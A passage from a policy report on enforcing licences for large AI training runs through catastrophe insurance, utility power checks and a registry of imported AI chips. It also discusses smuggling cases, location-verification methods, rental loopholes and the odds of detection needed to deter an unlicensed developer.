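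Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if something already makes a company too careless. Limited wealth is one such cause. A company with $1 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident than a $1 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. An insurer that had to pay for the larger accident would charge for that risk in advance.

This applies mainly to smaller AI developers. Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and firms such as Google and Microsoft could pay that themselves. For those firms, his argument for insurance relies on other distortions: they are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits competitors, and their managers may underestimate disasters that have never happened. He doesn't estimate how much insurance would correct any of these.

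Insurers also have to make an effort. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer with many small policies can wait for claims and then adjust its prices, but one that could lose billions at once has to study the risk first. Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse, but it seems to have reduced disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

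He compares two possible laws:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | No exclusions for the specified catastrophes |
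| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including captives | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |
| Result Trout expects | Insurers check little, and the largest developers insure themselves | A specialized insurer investigates the risk |

Trout would exclude pure captives, which insure only their parent company, because they would do little to restrain it.

Insurers he spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects nobody would sell cover above $500 million. He would encourage the leading developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did for damage to their own plants. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers into a joint pool. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which Google could easily afford but a small developer might not.

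Trout prefers a mutual insurer because the developers understand the technology and would pay for one another's accidents. The developers would also own the company that inspects them, and with only a few members, each would have influence over it. Trout would require a high financial rating to stop the mutual from charging too little. But a rating agency would judge whether the insurer could pay claims, which doesn't depend on whether a member has trained a model illegally.

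### The case against relying on insurers, and Weil's answer

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Companies can hide most AI failures, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. A fault in one widely used model could hit many policyholders at once, so insurers would probably exclude the largest risks or sell little cover. Insurers might then help customers avoid lawsuits without making their models safer. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports, tests and audits now, though they concede regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

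Trout accepts that insurers will have trouble telling a careful developer from a careless one, but argues that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage developers from growing too fast. A premium that rose with the number of FLOP could help limit training by acting as a tax on large runs, though a developer with enough money could still train whatever it liked.

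*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the harm. Several other recent proposals would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, with each developer choosing and paying its own auditor. Weil thinks these auditors would compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

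Governments would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without judging the models. Insurers could hire the same experts an auditor would. They could base premiums on the compute used in training, safety tests and how widely the developer releases a model. A new frontier training run would trigger a fresh review, giving the insurer a reason to ask about the run before it began.

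Weil doesn't claim that relying on insurers would work for the worst disasters. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A loss of that size would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also discusses making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear reactor owners do.

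Weil believes that measures against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, also reduce catastrophic risk. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can identify those measures or check that developers have taken them. The record of cyber insurance supports their doubt about checking, but most of it comes from a competitive market with many customers and modest policies. Nobody has tried Weil's mandatory insurance or Trout's single specialized insurer on AI.

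Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that such insurance probably won't work without liability law, because a company that doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes has nothing to insure.

### Bills on auditors and insurance

The bills that Weil discusses concern auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organizations, which would report to federal officials. The bill doesn't require liability insurance, and Weil says Congress would have to amend it to add such a requirement.

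California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private organization's standards, but it failed this session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that allows up to five verification organizations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court without giving it full immunity. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

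An audit law could still help enforce a training license. Congress could require auditors to confirm that a developer had a license for each of its large training runs, and property insurers could ask for that confirmation. Someone would also have to look for developers that never hired an auditor.

### Checking a license and pricing a catastrophe

An insurer could check a training license more easily than the price at which oil was sold, because it could look up the license in the licensing agency's database instead of relying on a chain of private statements. A declaration that a site hosts no large training run is more like an oil-price attestation, which an insurer can keep on file but usually can't verify.

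Data centers are easier to target than tankers in one respect, because they stay at the same address. A shipowner can rename a vessel, register it in another country and send it to a port with looser rules, which is partly why the EU has to keep adding to its list. Once the agency had listed a data center, its owner couldn't disguise it as a different one, although the developer could move its chips or rent others.

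A tanker has to keep visiting ports, where officials can ask for its insurance certificate. A data center faces no comparable check once its power is on, and a developer could go without insurance if it has no lender to require it. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, but it would have to decide whose certificates count. India's acceptance of Russian insurers and the Commission's undefined phrase "insured in Russia" show how important that decision is.

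The tanker insurance clubs started with about 90 percent of their market and still lost hundreds of ships as customers. Data center insurers don't have a comparable joint organization. If Congress banned cover for listed sites and other countries didn't join, insurers in those countries could take over some of the business.

Pricing catastrophic harm is different from enforcing public rules and would do little to help catch unlicensed developers. Trout limits his theory to accidents and writes that insurers "will never replace the police". A specialized insurer could be a useful second inspector of developers that do apply for a license, but creating one could take years, and nobody yet knows what its cover would cost.

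A legislature should therefore keep the license check by property insurers separate from the requirement to carry catastrophe cover. Property insurers could start checking a license database as soon as one existed. If the law also required $2 billion of catastrophe cover for every license, and nobody sold that cover, the agency would have to refuse every applicant or waive the rule.

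## Disclosure of AI chip imports

Utilities and insurers deal with a site, but customs officers usually deal with the hardware before it gets there. Import papers currently show that a company has brought in computer equipment, but they seldom show how many AI chips the equipment contains or where the chips will run.

### From the factory to the data center

TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for most advanced AI chips and packages each one with stacks of fast memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that only three companies make this memory and that nobody else can match TSMC's packaging at scale. They think inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, because there are so few factories to watch.

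Contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers, often in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States. A chip can therefore cross the American border by itself, on a board or inside a finished server. If a factory in Texas imports the boards and builds the servers, the customs entry gives the factory's address and doesn't mention the data center. Some imported chips are partly made in the United States. TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

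### What a customs declaration contains

An American importer generally files an entry summary within ten working days after customs releases the goods. The summary lists the importer of record, the ultimate consignee (who receives the goods), the tariff code, a short description, the quantity, the value, the manufacturer and the country of origin. The importer of record can be the owner, the buyer or a customs broker acting for one of them. For an AI server, the importer of record may well be the manufacturer or a distributor, and the consignee's address may be a warehouse.

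Customs shares import entries with other agencies that enforce import rules, and the Census Bureau publishes totals, but the public can't see individual entries. Trade-data companies sell information from ship manifests. However, a lot of AI hardware travels by air, and in *Panjiva v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2020) a federal appeals court held that the law on disclosing manifests doesn't extend to aircraft.

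Tariff codes don't identify AI chips well because they sort goods by type of machine. AI servers share code 8471.50 with ordinary servers. Accelerator cards and boards can fall under 8471.80 or 8473.30, along with many other computer units and parts. Import quantities don't show how many AI chips arrived, because a server with eight H100s and an office server with none each count as one unit.

Customs codes do not separate AI servers from other computers, so trade statistics cannot show how many AI chips enter the United States. The number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (CCIA, 2026), an analysis by a technology trade group. Importers were probably buying AI servers in place of cheaper machines, but the codes cannot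 confirm this. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). That would buy 5.7 million H100s at $25,000 each, but the true number of AI chips must be much lower because the total includes ordinary servers and all the other parts of AI servers.

To tax certain AI chips in January 2026, the government had to add technical limits to the tariff codes. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) sets limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A 25 percent duty applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500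 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. This range covers Nvidia's H200. The H100 has the same TPP, about 15,800, but slower memory, so the duty does not apply to it. The much faster B200 is above the range. A second narrow range covers AMD's MI325X.

Importers therefore already have to know a chip's specifications to file correctly. But the H100 and B200 go under the same heading as all other equipment in those three codes that falls outside the two ranges, so the tariff doesn't produce a count of AI chips.

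A federal committee of customs, census and trade officials can create new statistical codes without an act of Congress. Separate codes for AI accelerators and AI servers would be an easy first step, though they would improve import totals without showing where the hardware went.

### What a disclosure rule would add

No country has the full disclosure rule described here. It would build on the existing entry:

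| Information | Customs entry today | With the disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | Importer of record and consignee | Also the buyer and the company that controls it |
| What the goods are | Tariff code and short description | Chip model, and chips in each server |
| How many | Units, whatever is inside them | Number of chips, with serial numbers |
| Where they are going | Consignee's address | Address of the data center |
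| What happens later | Nothing | Notice of installation, resale, relocation or scrapping |

Importers, particularly distributors holding stock, often don't know the final address when chips arrive. They could declare a warehouse and file the data center's address later. Gun importers similarly have up to 15 days after customs releases the weapons to send federal officials the serial numbers. The law could forbid anyone to switch on a server containing imported chips until its owner has filed the installation address, although officials would have trouble enforcing that without a way to communicate with the chips.

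American law already sets the maximum civil penalty for a fraudulent customs entry at the domestic value of the goods, which would be about $810 million for the H100s in the 90-day run. Customs would have to prove fraud to impose the full penalty, and the false statement has to be material. A licensing law should therefore state that the chip model, number and address are material.

### From declarations to a chip registry

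A chip registry would combine these entries into one record for each chip. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 H100 servers through five importers, in 20 shipments of 50 servers. Each shipment has only 400 chips, so none attracts attention. If they all go to one address, the registry's software adds them up to 8,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and an official asks the owner for its training license. If they go to five addresses, the software has to link all five to the same company, and it could fail if the company used fronts that share no directors or owners on paper.

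The registry should also get data from sellers, since Nvidia and the server manufacturers know which serial numbers they shipped and to whom. If a manufacturer reports sending 400 chips to an importer who declares 40 graphics cards, software can flag the difference before anyone inspects the shipment. An importer would then need the seller's help to make a false declaration without being detected.

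Records usually become inaccurate when chips are resold. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each exported chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands. That body could be the export agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A domestic registry could give sellers a reason to report sales by holding them responsible for a chip, including what the buyer does with it, until the buyer confirms the transfer.

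### Checking that a chip is where the registry says

An inspector can read serial numbers, but visiting every data center is expensive. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favors a check based on delay, combined with a central registry. A trusted computer called a landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long that took:

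maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark server in Dallas messages a chip and gets the answer 6 milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most about 600 kilometers away and can't be in Shenzhen. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than the signal's speed allows. The method is therefore harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. IAPS judges that a software-only version is feasible soon and relatively cheap.

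The method works better for export controls than for a training license. An export official mostly wants to know whether a chip is in the wrong country, but a licensing agency needs to know which building it's in. Moving a chip 20 kilometers changes the round-trip time by only 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays can easily hide. The agency could confirm that 8,000 chips were still near Dallas, but it would have to send someone to find out whether they were in the registered data center or an undeclared warehouse nearby.

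A chip in a crate can't respond to a delay check, and Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing. She suggests using them to find anomalies and then following up with video or a visit. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage it or fake the feed with AI. An owner might also extract a chip's secret key and use it to have another machine near the landmark respond in the chip's place. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call for more research on protecting such hardware from physical tampering, including by governments.

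The CSET researchers consider location checks affordable, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and expect them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also think the debate has given too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the more basic objection that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for somebody with ties to China.

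An on-chip meter that counted operations would come closer to what a license requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such meters as still needing research. It cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

### Export and import rules in late 2026

The strictest existing rules apply to exports. American companies need licenses to send advanced AI chips to China and many other places. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need the new license for those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

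The same rule covers rented computing. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. About 760 H100s reach that level, and they would take roughly 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Linked data centers count together, and the rule applies even if an owner changes the chips' use after export. A licensing law could borrow both provisions.

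Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 export law to skip advance notice and comment. An import disclosure rule probably couldn't rely on that law and would have to go through the slower notice-and-comment process or through Congress.

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exporters have a way to verify whether advanced chips have been diverted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits, certifications by American companies and delay-based checks as acceptable methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller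 tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, negotiators added it to the annual defense bill, whose text came out on December 8, and both chambers still had to vote.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, though he had nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, makes a sensible complaint about the committee's version in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). It calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who can predict an audit can move the evidence first.

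The Act covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would create no record of chips in American data centers. Commerce could still use the same software at home if Congress told it to. (Sanders's moratorium bill also has an export clause.)

The January tariff is the closest American rule to a disclosure requirement for chip imports. An importer of a taxed chip can avoid the 25 percent duty by declaring an exempt use. One exemption covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, and others cover research, startups, repairs and government use. The duty on 8,000 chips at $25,000 each would be $50 million, so importers have a strong reason to file the declaration. A legislature could make the data center exemption conditional on registering the chips. It would also have to close the research and startup exemptions, or a developer planning a slow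 training run on 13 megawatts would use one of those.

The data center exemption may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that a review due on July 1 had not appeared, and in October CCIA described the exemption as still under review.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' advance notice to export, transship or carry American AI chips through the country. The permit helps the authorities find chips that are leaving or passing through, but doesn't regulate what a data center in Johor computes. In November 2026, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Korean outlet iNews24.

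India began requiring an online import authorization for laptops, tablets and servers in late 2023 and has since extended the scheme for limited periods. Importers state how much they plan to bring in. The scheme is meant to monitor the country's dependence on foreign computers, so it is of little use for finding AI clusters, but it shows that a large country can require permits for server imports.

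| Rule | Status | What officials learn | Main gap for a training license |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licenses | In force, wider since November 2026 | Buyer, destination and declared use | Chips used in the United States |
| Chip Security Act | In the defense bill, awaiting votes | Whether exported chips have moved | Chips used in the United States |
| US chip tariff | In force since January 2026 | Declared use of a few chip models | Most models, and all addresses |
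| Malaysian permit | In force since July 2025 | US AI chips leaving or in transit | Chips that stay in Malaysia |
| Indian authorization | Started in 2023, extended since | Volume of server imports | Chip models and users |

### How many chips researchers can already trace

A registry would have existing data to build on. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has used company disclosures and analysts' estimates to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to an owning company. They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

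Ownership of AI chips is easy to trace because it is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Most of Google's AI computing power comes from chips it designed itself. A registry based on sales would miss these chips because Google never buys them as finished products from a chip vendor. The law should therefore apply to anyone who takes possession of an AI chip.

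Chip locations are much harder to establish. The facilities that Epoch identified hold only 15 percent of the total, about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch looked only for large sites, found candidates in public sources, and confirmed them with permits, company documents and satellite images. A government with legal powers should do much better. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The one-year run on 13 megawatts is only just large enough for satellites to find reliably.

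Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. These chips would be enough for about 420 one-year training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, if someone could gather them into clusters. Most are presumably scattered among businesses with no interest in pooling them.

Even a complete list of owners wouldn't identify who is training models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. The registry would also need the name of any customer who rents a large block of chips.

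### What smuggling shows about the records

Smugglers have been getting around paperwork on AI chips for years. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for 17 one-year training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The range is wide because the evidence consists mostly of press reports, online listings and guesses about how many sales go unnoticed. CSET wrote in September 2026 that the exact volume was still unknown.

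Prosecutions give firmer numbers, though only for schemes that investigators found. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors said others in the network relabeled the chips with a fake company's name and described them on shipping papers as ordinary computer parts. At $25,000 a chip, $160 million is about 6,400 chips, somewhat fewer than a one-year training run requires.

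In a larger, still unproven case, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro in March 2026 on allegations of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). This appears to be the same case that *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes, in which the Justice Department charged three people over $2.5 billion of AI chips. By the same arithmetic, $2.5 billion would buy up to 100,000 chips, enough for three 90-day runs at once. Servers have other expensive parts, so the real number of chips is probably lower.

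AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. This one smuggling channel moved enough hardware for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and the buyer had no obvious need for it.

These smugglers were moving chips out of reach of American law. A developer planning an unlicensed training run in Ohio could import its chips openly, since owning them would be legal, and would need to lie only about their use or address. That would take less effort than smuggling, but the chips would stay within reach of American inspectors and courts.

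### What an import rule would miss

Customs has no record of a chip that never crosses the border. This gap will grow if more packaging moves to the United States, because a chip could then go from an Arizona factory to a Texas server plant and on to a data center without a customs entry. The remedy is to start the registry at the factory and treat the customs entry as one later check.

Chips already in data centers are a more immediate problem, because a rule that took effect in 2027 would not apply to anything imported before then. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing hardware, after which inspectors could concentrate on finding the rest. Officials could compare the declarations with manufacturers' past sales, but they may be unable to trace resold chips past a broker who kept no serial numbers or has gone out of business.

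False declarations would still be possible, and the agencies that would have to catch them are short of resources. Avellar says the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, which she thinks would not be enough. She suggests using accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

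A developer can also avoid importing chips by renting computers abroad. The November export rule wouldn't stop an American developer from doing this, because its restriction on renting applies to companies from embargoed countries, and its exemption makes it easier for American companies to put chips in Malaysia or Brazil. Those terms make sense for keeping computing power away from China, but they leave a serious gap in a limit on training. Commerce would at least learn from the exporter's reports where the chips went. A licensing law could punish an American company for training without a license anywhere in the world, but the agency would need foreign cloud companies or governments to tell it about the training run.

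Developers would object to the registry because competitors could use it to infer their plans. A competitor who learned that a company had installed 100,000 new chips in one building could estimate the size of its next model and perhaps the release date. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about trade secrets when the chips themselves do the reporting. The agency could keep addresses and serial numbers sealed, as it would applicants' names, and match the chips with power and insurance records internally. It would also have to protect the database unusually well, since a full list of where the country keeps its AI chips would be valuable to foreign spies and thieves.

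## What the three levers together would cost an unlicensed developer

Suppose Congress made it a crime to begin a training run of 10^26 FLOP without a license and included all three levers in the law. Utilities could not energize a site above 20 megawatts without a certificate from the licensing agency. Insurers would have to stop covering any site on the agency's list, and importers would have to register every AI chip with the address where it will run. No country has such a law. The table compares three ways to carry out the earlier example, a 90-day run on 32,500 H100s. "Assumed" marks a guess made for illustration.

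| Where | Cost of the run | Record it leaves | Who could refuse | Added delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American site | $1.6 billion to build | Connection request, meter readings, chip registrations, insured values, building permits | Utility, insurers and lender, permit offices, customs | None if the agency believes a false declaration; a year if the utility refuses power (assumed) | None, or about $290 million for the year |
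| Rented chips in the United States | $190 million to $250 million | Rental contract, payments, the rental company's usage logs | Rental company, landlord | A few weeks (assumed) | None, or about $190 million if the owner charges double for the risk (assumed) |
| Rented chips abroad | About the same (assumed) | Exporter's reports, foreign contract, payments | Foreign rental company, its government, the Commerce Department before chips ship | One to three months (assumed) | None, or about $190 million on the same assumption |

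### A new site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a large AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, roughly two-thirds of it for computing hardware. At that rate, a 53-megawatt site costs about $1.6 billion, including $1.1 billion of hardware.

All three levers apply here, and an honest developer would get no further than energization. A developer who falsely declares that the site will only serve users would pass the utility, the insurer and customs without delay. The levers would not hinder that developer until somebody compared the records or visited the building.

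If the utility did refuse, the developer would mainly lose time. In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt American data center over 12 years. They found that opening a year late reduced its value by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent. The proportional loss for a 53-megawatt center would be about $290 million. This figure is rough because the calculation assumes newer chips and a business that rents them out for years, whereas an unlicensed developer may care about only one AI model. The developer could also avoid much of the delay by generating power on site, if it can get the turbines.

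Spread over a year, the run would draw 13 megawatts and stay below the utility's threshold, but it would still show up in the registry, and the developer would fall behind its competitors. Parshall uses a formula to estimate the longest training run worth starting. If a run would take longer than that, the developer would do better to wait and start later with better hardware and methods. At today's rates of progress and spending growth, the maximum is about four and a half months. Parshall assumes progress would be slower under a strict international limit, which raises the maximum to about two years. A regime that slowed the industry would therefore also make it more worthwhile to evade the rules with a long, low-power run.

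### Rented chips

For one run, renting chips is much cheaper than building a site. The run takes about 70 million chip-hours (32,500 chips for 2,160 hours). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 per chip-hour for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At those prices, the run would cost about $192 million to $248 million, roughly an eighth to a sixth of the cost of a new site.

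Large clusters do come up for rent. In November, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarized in TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*. SpaceX began offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so one tenant could finish the run there in about 59 days for $350 million. The hourly price is well above the EconoTimes figures, which cover an older chip and a different market sample. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026, which would make a large block of chips easier to find.

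A developer can rent an entire existing data center and gain an enormous amount of computing without a new grid connection or newly imported chips. SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after failing to make it work well with its other data centers (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

If the developer rented its computing capacity, the utility, the property insurer and the customs office would have no dealings with it. Their records would name the owner of the site or the chips. Stopping the developer would depend on whether the rental company asked for a training license. The three levers don't require the company to ask, but they would give it a reason to, because the owner could lose its power and insurance over what a tenant did.

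A tenant might also divide its order among several companies so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to keep each one below the amount that banks must report under money-laundering rules. Bank regulators respond by adding up a customer's transactions. To do the same, a licensing agency would need reports on rentals well below the threshold, with the name of whoever ultimately controls each customer.

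### The same run abroad

American sites hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union hosted less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the American share has not changed, about 5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI has counted are in other countries. The run needs less than 1 percent of those 5 million. Some are in China and most are presumably in use, but a developer with $200 million to spend could probably find enough.

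Building abroad wouldn't necessarily take longer than building at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project in the United Arab Emirates takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. The estimate leaves out delays from the war with Iran, which could easily cancel that advantage. They also ranked ten countries by how much a 100-megawatt data center would be worth in each. The United States and the Emirates were the top two, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A licensing scheme that delayed construction by a year could therefore send lawful projects abroad along with unlawful ones.

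Allied governments could help by adopting the same license, or by making their cloud companies ask foreign customers for one. Finland, for example, now has only the AI Act's duty to notify the Commission. Agreement among a few countries with a lot of chips would matter more than a treaty with a hundred signatories, because a country without a large cluster would need several years before it could host the run.

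The United States could act alone through export controls, since most chips in those countries are American designs. The November export rule, which already depends on who a foreign data center's customers are, takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Commerce could likewise allow chip exports only to data centers that agree to refuse large jobs from unlicensed developers. Data centers that hope to buy the next generation of chips would have good reason to comply, though the condition wouldn't bind those that already have all the chips they want.

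None of this would affect a Chinese developer working in China. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) says that China added more than 400 gigawatts of power in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States, and typically issues construction permits in three to six months. Anthropic was arguing for faster American permits, which would benefit it. Building is also cheaper in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center, excluding its computers, costs $2.4 billion there and $4 billion in the United States. China's disadvantage is its chips, which are less efficient because of export controls. If the United States relaxed those controls while limiting training at home, it would give up its main means of slowing an unlicensed run in China.

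### Matching the records

A developer that owns its site has to give information for its grid permit, its insurance and its chip imports, and the three records ought to agree. Chips need a predictable amount of power, and they cost enough that an owner who insures them will list them. An agency with all three records can estimate the number of chips from each and check whether the estimates match.

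Two methods give similar power estimates for the H100. Parshall's measurements and cooling allowance come to about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, which gives 1.75 kilowatts for a 700-watt H100. The $1.1 billion of hardware at the example site works out to about $33,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server and network.

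Now take an invented company that registers 20,000 H100s at a data center in Ohio. They should need between 26 and 42 megawatts, depending on the cooling, and the hardware should be worth about $670 million. The agency finds this instead:

| Record | What it shows | H100s implied |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | 20,000 H100s delivered | 20,000 |
| Utility | Peak demand of 12 megawatts | 5,700 to 9,200 |
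| Insurer | $240 million of computing hardware | About 7,200 |

The utility's and the insurer's figures roughly match, so nearly 13,000 chips are probably somewhere else or switched off. Running together, those chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

An official would start by asking the company to explain. The chips might be in crates waiting for the next block of power, or the company might have sold them and forgotten to file the transfer. Both explanations are easy to check, since the official can count the crates or ask the buyer to confirm the sale. If the company can't account for the chips within a couple of weeks, the agency should inspect the data center and any other site the company controls.

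The comparison has to use the value the owner declares for each location, not the policy limit. The agency also has to allow for wide errors, because cooling estimates are so uncertain that a 20 percent gap between chips and power means nothing. If it sent inspectors after every such gap, it would waste most of their time.

The developer could try to make the records match by lying consistently, but it can't change what the meter recorded, and its insurer could deny a later claim because of a false value. A developer with enough cash to insure itself avoids the risk of a denied claim and leaves the agency with only two records to compare.

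Matching records can reveal chips that are missing from a site or from the registry, but not the misuse of chips that are where they should be. If a company truthfully registers 32,500 H100s, draws 53 megawatts and insures everything at full value, its records will agree even while it trains without a license. To catch this, the agency needs fast power meters, inspections or a whistleblower.

### When evasion pays

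Whether any of this deters a developer depends on the odds of getting caught and on what it would lose. Parshall takes the standard condition from the theory of arms-control inspections. A developer that cares only about the average outcome will evade the law if

P(caught) × penalty < (1 − P(caught)) × gain

which is the same as

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Suppose the model would be worth $1 billion to the developer after subtracting the cost of the run. The table shows how likely detection would have to be to make evasion unprofitable.

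| What the developer loses if caught | Detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 99.9% |
| $50 million fine | 95% |
| $190 million of rent already paid | 84% |
| $1 billion of hardware | 50% |
| $5 billion, for the whole site and its future earnings | 17% |

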